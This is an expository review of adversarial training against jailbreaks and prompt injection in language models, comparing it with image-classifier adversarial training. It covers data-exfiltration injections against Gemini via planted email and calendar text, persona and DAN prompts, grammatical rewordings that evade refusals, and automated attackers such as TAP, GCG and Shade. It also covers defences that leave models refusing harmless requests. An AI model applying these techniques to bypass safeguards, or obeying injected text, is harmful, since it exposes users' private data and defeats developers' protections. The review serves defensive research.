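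To test whether training data caused this, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, which had no prior safety training. They trained one model with safety examples phrased only as commands, another with safety examples in mixed forms, and a third with none. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data for the first two. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each model answered at least once in ten tries.

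| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training on commands protected the model against statements almost as well as against commands, but barely protected it against conditionals. For the past tense, most of the gap comes from using a question (0% to 38%), and the tense adds another 20 points.

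Mixed training brought seven of the eight forms down to 13% or less, but made commands, the most obvious form, much less safe. Klerings and colleagues suggest two reasons: the mixed set contained fewer harmful commands, and the rest of the training data consisted mainly of commands that the model should obey. The mixed set also used the same kinds of rewording as the test, so the experiment shows that including a form in training works, but not that including many forms protects against a new one. Klerings and colleagues say they don't intend mixed training as a general fix.

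Poor coverage seems to have taught the models a shortcut like those that prompt-injection defences learn. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time in every grammatical form, so changing the grammar had not hidden the harm. In a small Gemma 2 model, Klerings and colleagues found an internal feature associated with commands and strengthened it. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form. When they strengthened random features instead, it refused only 18% of these requests.

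The shortcut is only part of the rule the model learned. Three models refused at most 1% of everyday commands, so a command must also look somewhat harmful to be refused. The make-up of the safety data doesn't fully explain the problem either. Commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts in three public training collections, but the safety examples in two of them had a more even mix of commands and questions. Models trained on those two still showed the gap, which Klerings and colleagues attribute to the many commands in the rest of the data.

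### From one patch to the next

Developers seem to have blocked some famous jailbreaks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. These succeeded on at least 95% of requests to Vicuna, but never on GPT-4o and at most 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded more often on the latter two models, at 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

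A persona prompt thus made a harmful request slightly more likely to fail, much as FGSM noise helped Kurakin and colleagues' network classify photographs. The differences were only a few requests out of 100. Luo and Han think safety training on fixed personas is the likely cause. The protection did not extend to every disguise. Another template, which hides the request inside a different kind of task, succeeded within 36 tries on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.

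Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks extend more easily to close variants of those attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defence adapts after seeing one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They left the main model unchanged and fine-tuned a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach it. Another language model generated up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful goals, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless prompts.

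Averaged over three main models, the filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same attacks and by 93.6% for unseen variants, which included a different cipher and a different fictional wrapping for the request. Wrong refusals rose only slightly. Much of the reduction came from training on the imitations. The average success rate over both test sets was about 1.3% with the full set of imitations, compared with 12% when the filter was trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead.

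Another type of filter blocked any prompt that matched automatically written text patterns. With one example of each attack, it cut the success rate of those same attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage on unseen variants than the fine-tuned filter did.

Peng and colleagues' variants all derive from attacks the filter had seen, so the results don't show how it would handle a seventh kind of jailbreak. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until the updated filter let it through. They warn that attackers who know how the filter adapts might design prompts to exploit it. The approach also requires someone to notice the first successful attack, which is too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

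## Models trained on known attacks, tested by attackers who adapt

In two studies from 2025, attackers kept adapting to language models that had been trained on known attacks. These tests are the closest counterpart to running PGD on a network trained with FGSM.

### Three defences that train on attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include Tramèr and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three of the defences train the model itself: StruQ and Meta SecAlign against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model trained with a successor to SecAlign. Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal representations when it starts to produce something harmful. Its developers offered it as an alternative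 to adversarial training, but Nasr and colleagues group it with the other two because its training also uses generated attacks.

The researchers tested these defences with two automated attackers. In both, a language model proposes an attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. One attacker is trained on its scores with reinforcement learning and is given the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. The other searches for attacks by building on its more promising earlier attempts.

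The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The reinforcement-learning attacker had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

The attacks in the StruQ test only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, a goal taken from StruQ's own evaluation. Most of them posed as instructions from the system. StruQ trains a model to disregard instructions in the data field whoever appears to have written them, so the model had probably learned to ignore the kinds of injection in its training data rather than all instructions in that field.

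Automated attacks can also make a defense look weaker than it is. When the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the text around it, it learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. These attacks scored highly but revealed little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

The AgentDojo results are more complete because they cover the same search attack on several models, with and without defences. PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard are separate filters trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

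| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta SecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None added | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
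| GPT-5 Mini | None added | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

Meta SecAlign's training cut the fixed attack's success rate to 5%, a seventh of its former level, but the search attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The training did slow the search attack, raising the median number of queries it needed from 14 to 37, but a program can easily make 37 queries, and the search was allowed 800. Adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign lowered the fixed attack's success rate further, to 1%, while the search attack's rose to 99%.

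PIGuard looks like the best of the filters, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks may come from blocking too much.

The search attack succeeded by trying encodings, other languages, unusual formats and various disguises, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. A defence can therefore fail even when every general type of attack used against it is already public.

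Adapting an attack does not always take long. In tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, AI4I found that successful jailbreaks usually came within one or two revisions, and that further attempts added little.

### The comparison with vision

Nasr and colleagues write that their results "mirror the lessons learned from adversarial training on vision models", where training on pre-computed or weak attacks fails quickly once the attacker adapts. In their view, only training that optimises the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the space of attacks it used.

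This is broadly right, but it doesn't distinguish pre-computed attacks, which a model can't weaken, from attacks like FGSM, which it can. FGSM is also inside the training loop, so being in the loop isn't enough. They also cite Wong and colleagues' paper for the failure of weak attacks, but its main result was that single-step training can work if the step starts from a random point.

Their own experiments show the same pattern in a language-model defence, Data Sentinel, which detects prompt injection. Its developers fine-tuned it with a minimax objective meant to prepare it for adaptive attackers. The reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it and redirected the main model to the attacker's task about as well as with no defence.

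It's also unclear from the success rates why the trained models failed. Meta SecAlign might have learned the signature of its training attacks, or its training might have covered too few kinds of injection. Li and colleagues' tests with harmless prompts support the first explanation for StruQ and the original SecAlign, since both made models much more likely to leave a question unanswered when it came late in the prompt. Coverage must matter too, because Meta SecAlign's developers trained it on template attacks without tools, while AgentDojo tests agents that use tools.

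### People against programs

People are still better than programs at writing prompts that attack a model, though a simple program finds harmful image noise far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched how the agent reacted, but did not know whether a defence was in place.

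The search attack was also tested on 29 of the combinations of scenario, model and defence. It succeeded on 20 of them (69%), while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

This comparison gives the human attackers an advantage. They got credit for a scenario if any participant broke it, and hundreds might try, whereas the search ran only once on each scenario and its results vary a lot from run to run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are better evidence that having many different attackers helps than that the typical human has any special talent for attacking.

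Even so, the search missed nine scenarios that someone could break. By comparison, PGD missed harmful changes on only about 1% of images for the small digit networks that Wong and colleagues verified exactly. A developer who treats the search attack as the worst case will therefore underestimate the worst case by much more than if they relied on PGD for digits.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

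*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train Gemini, a large commercial model, to resist prompt injection, and then attacks the trained model. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event where an attacker has planted text. The attacker is trying to make Gemini pass on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, by sending an email or editing the event.

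The Gemini evaluation used three automated attacks. TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request. Each attack has to produce one text that works in many conversations, because the attacker doesn't know what the user has discussed with Gemini. An attack's success rate is the share of held-out conversations in which its best text extracted the private information.

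The researchers built the fine-tuning data in three steps:

1. They generated a large variety of realistic conversations, with different tools, topics and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three attacks and used the successful injections as examples for another model, which produced many thousands of variations. They inserted these into the conversations.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a good answer by running the model again with an added warning not to reveal private information. They kept an answer only if it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

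The researchers then trained Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with the good answers. These answers came from the model itself, so they were close to its normal style, which reduced the risk of making it worse at other things. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

Once an injection was in the fine-tuning data, it no longer changed with the model, much like the noise from Tramèr and colleagues' frozen networks. But the researchers made the data far more varied than a handful of templates because they expected that training on a few hand-written attacks would not protect against new ones. To test whether the protection would spread to other tools, they trained on the email function and left out the calendar.

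### Old attacks and new ones on Gemini 2.5

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the training seemed to have generalised well.

Then they ran the three attacks again, this time directly on Gemini 2.5. The table compares the success rates for stealing a passport number.

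| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say that without these further attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The static test changed the tools but kept injections that an attacker had fitted to the old model. Such an injection can fail because the new model resists injections in general, or because it responds differently to that particular wording. Running the attack again on the new model helps distinguish these explanations. In the calendar scenario, TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best injection for Gemini 2.5, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

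The 18% static figure pools many injections and several kinds of private information, while the 94.6% adaptive figure is for the best injection in one scenario. Part of the gap comes from choosing the best injection, but an attacker would make the same choice, so the higher figure is more relevant to security.

These comparisons also don't include a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, so it's hard to say how much difference the training made. Some of the fall from 92% to 18% might have happened with any new model, because the old injections were selected for their success on Gemini 2.0. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more susceptible to injections in ordinary language, which would hide some of the training's benefit. They had already seen that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

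The calendar tool's absence from training doesn't fully explain the 94.6%, because the protection did carry over to that tool against Actor-Critic, whose success fell by the same proportion, about 38%, in the email and calendar scenarios. TAP's results do fit that explanation. The success of TAP, the strongest attack, fell by almost half in the email scenario and hardly at all in the calendar one.

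Later results from Nasr and colleagues suggest the same. Shi and colleagues used their procedure to develop the Gemini 2.5 models, but Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, after a median of 13 queries. The attack's task was easier, because it could fit each injection to a single scenario.

### When attacking directly works worse

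Before training Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, including warnings in the prompt and separate classifiers. They attacked each defence in two ways. In the transferred attack, they optimised the injections against Gemini 2.0 without the defence, then tried the same injections with the defence in place. In the direct attack, they optimised the injections with the defence already in place.

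Three attacks and eight defences gave 24 comparisons. The direct attack did at least as well in 16 of them, and often much better. For instance, Actor-Critic's success rate against Spotlighting rose from 18.0% to 82.4%. The direct attack did worse in the other eight, though only slightly in two of them. The table shows the remaining six.

| Defence | Attack | Transferred | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
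| Another model paraphrases the email or event | Actor-Critic | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Another model paraphrases the email or event | Beam Search | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| A filter blocks improbable text | Beam Search | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| A filter blocks improbable text | TAP | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| A classifier checks whether Gemini obeyed the retrieved text | Actor-Critic | 68.2% | 5.0% |
| A classifier checks whether Gemini obeyed the retrieved text | TAP | 37.6% | 10.8% |

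In image research, a transferred attack that beats a direct one is a standard sign of gradient masking. Shi and colleagues suspect that something similar happens here, with working injections still existing but the defended system giving the attack a noisy or uneven signal to optimise. For example, a classifier that simply blocks most attempts gives an attacker little idea of which ones came close.

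They didn't test this explanation. Automated attacks on language models vary from run to run, so luck may account for some of the differences, though probably not for a drop from 68.2% to 5.0%.

Whatever the cause, the result shows that adaptive tests, like static ones, can make a defence look stronger than it is. If the researchers had only attacked the classifier directly, the highest attack success rate would have been 14.8%, from Beam Search, and the classifier would have looked like a strong defence. The transferred attack got past it more than two-thirds of the time, and this higher figure is the safer one to use.

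All of this masking, if it is masking, comes from the design of add-on defences. It isn't evidence that adversarial training led Gemini 2.5 to weaken attacks, as FGSM training did with Tramèr and colleagues' networks. Still, it is reasonable to suspect masking in Beam Search's 0% success rate in the calendar scenario. Beam Search keeps the random tokens that most raise the probability of the response the attacker wants. Gemini 2.5 might truly resist random tokens, it might recognise gibberish as a sign of an attack, or it might give the search too weak a signal to follow. TAP's 94.6% success rate in the same scenario shows only that the model wasn't safe, despite the 0%. A version of Tramèr and colleagues' transfer test, using random-token injections optimised on other models, would help to separate these explanations.

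### What the partial gains are worth

Shi and colleagues report that the training reduced attack success by about 47% on average, and they don't conclude that it failed. By their figures, the mean success rate fell 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, so attacks became less than half as successful. The training didn't noticeably harm the model's general abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers.

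The average somewhat overstates how much the training helped, because about 60% of the improvement came from Beam Search, the attack that adds random tokens. The mean success rate of the two attacks in ordinary language fell from 91% to 62%. Before the training, an attacker who could choose the best of the three methods was almost certain to succeed in both scenarios. Afterward, that attacker's success rate was 53.6% with email and 94.6% with the calendar.

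An attacker who copies old injections from the internet will fail far more often against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0, but one prepared to run TAP for a couple of thousand queries won't do much worse in the calendar scenario. The researchers put the cost of a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 at less than $10.

A better argument for partial gains is that they can add up. When Shi and colleagues added a warning after the retrieved text, telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning accounted for most of the drop, since TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time with the same warning on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. But the training seems to have removed about two-fifths of the remaining successes, a much larger proportion than it removed without the warning.

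Even this result has limits. A blanket warning sometimes gets in the way, such as when a user wants an assistant to share a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be overfitted to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the model. All the attacks on Gemini 2.5 used methods that had also helped to produce its training data. Shi and colleagues say that training may give some protection against other kinds of attack, but that nobody can measure it for attacks that are still unknown, so they recommend safeguards outside the model as well.

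### Stronger attackers in 2026

AI companies now report adaptive attacks in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions. By September, a new automated attacker was succeeding in 87% of its attempts in coding tasks against Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

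Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security. It reports that on a newer version of the benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5.

Gray Swan also ran two versions of an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained the earlier version on 40 coding scenarios using older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. It trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last column gives the share when probes also inspected incoming material for injections.

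| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 is the clearest case. The model and the scenarios were the same in both tests, but the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9% because the attacker had improved. Comparisons between models based on the earlier attacker were also misleading, since Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against it but slightly less safe against the stronger one. Sonnet 5, however, was the safest in both tests.

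The change looks smaller when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. The earlier attacker broke Opus 5 at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, and the stronger one did so in all 40. The 2.7% figure alone doesn't show that most scenarios were already vulnerable to an attacker who kept trying.

The figures for Fable 5.1 partly measure the older Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier can pass requests to that model when it detects content about hacking. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the most dangerous injections, because the classifier may have diverted them.

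Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many tries, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. The 90.9% therefore doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice, but it does show that the earlier attacker's low success rates were largely due to that attacker's own limits.

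The same doubt applies to some of the low figures elsewhere in the document. When models operated a graphical interface, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, but Gray Swan developed the stronger attacker for coding. In browser tests, no attack succeeded when Fable 5.1 ran with Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. The attackers had developed those injections against the older Opus 4.7, so the test shows that the safeguards stop existing attacks, but not whether they would stop new ones optimised against them.

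## Limited automated attackers inside the training loop

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of injections. A developer can instead keep an automated attacker running during training, so that it finds new prompts as the model changes. This can cover more of the possible attacks. But the attacks then depend on the model being trained, the same condition that makes the degenerate minimum possible in FGSM training.

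### How the loop works

Most versions use three language models: an attacker, a defender (the model that the developer wants to make safe) and a judge. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and rewrites it in a way that might get the defender to comply.
2. The defender replies.
3. The judge scores the reply for harm, and often checks that the rewritten prompt still asks for the original thing.
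4. The developer updates the attacker's parameters to make its more successful prompts more likely.
5. The developer updates the defender's parameters to make its safer replies more likely. Harmless requests are part of the mix, so that refusing everything scores badly.

The attacker depends on the defender less directly than FGSM depends on the network, because it learns from scores that depend on the defender's replies. On the defender's turn, training treats the attacker's prompts as fixed, as FGSM training does with its noise. So training doesn't directly reward the defender for making the attacker worse, but the defender can still do so as a side effect. If it refuses every attempt, for instance, the attacker can no longer learn from the scores which attempts came close.

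In 2017, after other researchers had proposed training a second network to generate adversarial images, Tramèr and colleagues warned that the generator's power would probably need careful tuning. If either network became too strong for the other, training could reach a similar degenerate minimum.

A falling attack success rate during training can mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has stopped finding good attacks. One way to tell is to run the attacker against a model without adversarial training, as Tramèr and colleagues did with noise from their adversarially trained networks. Another is to test the defender with attacks not used in its training.

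### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early defence of this kind, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which used GCG, the search for harmful suffixes, in place of an attacker model. GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, far too long to start afresh for every batch. R2D2 instead continued each attack from where it had last stopped, a method borrowed from fast adversarial training for images.

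R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. For each update, it picks eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Let x be an attack prompt, t the compliant reply that GCG is trying to produce, and f the probability that the model gives to a reply. Two of the training losses are

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

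The first loss makes the compliant reply less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of its pool of attacks to keep them varied.

Over 500 training updates, these settings give each prompt only about 40 GCG steps on average before a reset or the end of training. A full GCG run takes 500 steps, so R2D2 trained against a much weaker attack.

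Even so, GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the R2D2 model. By itself, this could mean either that few harmful suffixes remained or that GCG had become worse at finding them.

Other tests by Mazeika and colleagues suggest real improvement. R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack they tried, compared with a similar model without the training. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting a readable prompt. They concluded that training might need several different attacks.

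Later attacks showed that R2D2's protection was narrow. It failed almost completely in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense test, and an adaptive attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reached a 100% success rate against it.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2 to three small models. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. Crescendo is an attack that works over several turns of conversation.

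| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube3, 500 million parameters | 63% → 4% | 63% → 20% | 73% → 10% | 37% → 34% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 76% → 20% | 69% → 11% | 84% → 34% | 46% → 46% |
| H2O-Danube3, 4 billion | 49% → 3% | 74% → 36% | 87% → 19% | 47% → 46% |

PAIR's success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points on every model, although R2D2 never trains on PAIR, so a weaker GCG can't explain the drop. But before R2D2 training, these models had answered between half and three-quarters of plain harmful requests. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to refuse at all, which ordinary refusal training also teaches. Crescendo worked almost as well after the training as before it.

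### Attackers that repeat themselves

A trained attacker can write readable prompts quickly, but it tends to settle on very few of them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so an attacker that finds a prompt that works tends to repeat it. If one prompt works 90% of the time and another works 80% of the time, an attacker that only maximises its average score should always use the first, and a defender that trains against it would never see the second.

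Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how severe this problem can be in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained attackers against a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, had each write 1,024 prompts, and tested the same prompts on other models. The table shows the share of prompts that produced toxic replies. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and PPO is a more elaborate one, used here with a bonus for novel prompts.

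| Attacker's training | Gemma 2B (target) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

The REINFORCE attacker had converged on nearly identical prompts, which worked almost every time on the target but never on nine of the ten other models in the full test. The novelty bonus produced variety but no successful attacks.

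Lee and colleagues' remedy is a GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example above, the attacker would use the two prompts 53% and 47% of the time. The reward for a prompt x is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here y is the target's reply, and p(toxic | x, y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The last factor, the probability an ordinary language model gives the prompt, keeps the attacks readable. The constants β and γ set how much each factor counts. They are hard to balance, and safety-trained targets give toxic replies so rarely that the attacker has little to learn from. This is probably why the GFlowNet alone did badly on Gemma.

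A second stage fixes most of this. Lee and colleagues saved the successful, readable prompts that the GFlowNet found during training, then trained the original attacker model to imitate all of them equally. This took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first stage when the target was Llama 2.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma, each to refuse one attacker's prompts, and tested every copy on the prompts from all the attackers. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet prompts was the most robust against the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and no other copy could withstand the GFlowNet prompts.

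All the prompts came from attackers trained against the original Gemma, so lower success rates here show better defenders. But the experiment stopped after one round, before any attacker could adapt to the new defenders. The prompts also varied mostly in what they asked for, and Lee and colleagues leave disguised requests, or jailbreaks, to later work.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also found, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, that attackers trained this way repeat nearly identical attacks. They had a language model write a long list of different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts in a row, and they rewarded it for succeeding in a different style from its earlier attempts. The method works for both prompt injections and jailbreaks, and it produced considerably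 more varied attacks than earlier methods. They trained only the attacker, so their results don't show whether the extra variety would make a defender safer.

### Training both sides at once

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together with AdvGame, a method developed at Meta and described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Several of their design choices are meant to stop either side from winning in a useless way.

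Paulus and colleagues' first choice was to use separate models for attack and defence. In Self-RedTeam, an earlier method, one model plays both roles, so a single set of parameters determines both the attack and the defence, much as in FGSM training. An update that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests may then also teach it to refuse to write attacks, which Paulus and colleagues list as a possible degenerate solution. The safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 also wouldn't write attacks, so they used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker.

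AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal to getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or avoid answering a harmless one. If the attacker scored whenever the defender did badly, it could win with prompts that make the defender produce gibberish. The judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time, because language models are better at comparisons.

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests. PAIR, TAP and GCG ran directly against each finished model. The last column shows the success rate for AdvGame's own attacker with ten tries per request.

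| Model | Defence | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

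The last column is the closest thing in this literature to Tramèr and colleagues' transfer test. After training, the attacker still succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen, but on only 11.3% against the defender it had trained with. An attacker that had become weak would have failed against both. The results for PAIR and TAP, which adapt to the model and took no part in training, also suggest that the defender became stronger.

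The remaining attacks may not be rare. PAIR and TAP ran with their default settings, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that a larger search can find many more attacks. A harder test would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch. GCG's random-looking suffixes, which AdvGame deliberately excludes from its threat model, still worked about a quarter of the time.

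Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the success rates of fixed jailbreak collections against Qwen. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of persona prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
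| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the third row, the attacker learned only to write its prompts in the correct format. Most of the improvement remained, though WildJailbreak attacks succeeded about twice as often as with the full method. So an attacker that keeps learning helps, but on these tests it mattered less than a reliable judge or stable training. The last row refers to a running average of each model's parameters, which the full method uses to generate prompts and replies. Averaging parameters also helped a lot in adversarial training for images.

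The Llama results show the limits of a weak attacker more clearly. DAN prompts still succeeded 42.0% of the time after AdvGame, compared with 49.3% before. Three other defences for a closely related Llama model kept them to 1% or less. The share of harmless but jailbreak-like requests that Llama answered also fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was less capable and produced too few convincing examples of harmless requests that look dangerous. If so, training against a limited attacker can leave a defender refusing too many harmless requests as well as too few harmful ones.

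### When the defender gets too far ahead

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw one of the imbalances that Tramèr and colleagues had warned about. Their method, Microsoft's AdvGRPO, updates the attacker and defender in alternating blocks of ten steps. When both started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones.

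The way AdvGRPO learns makes it clear why this is a problem. For each harmful request, it runs eight separate attacks and compares each reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This advantage, after some further scaling, determines how much each attempt changes the model. Suppose one of eight attacks partly works, so the defender's reward is 0.2 for that reply and 1 for the other seven. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. The bad reply gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each good one about +0.4, so the defender learns to avoid the bad one. If all eight attacks fail equally, every reward is the same, so AdvGRPO sets the advantages to zero and the defender learns nothing from that request. The attacker learns nothing from its failure either, although a separate score for well-written prompts still gives it some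 guidance.

FGSM training can lose its signal in a similar way, but only after the network changes so that the attack works badly, whereas an automated attacker can be weak from the start.

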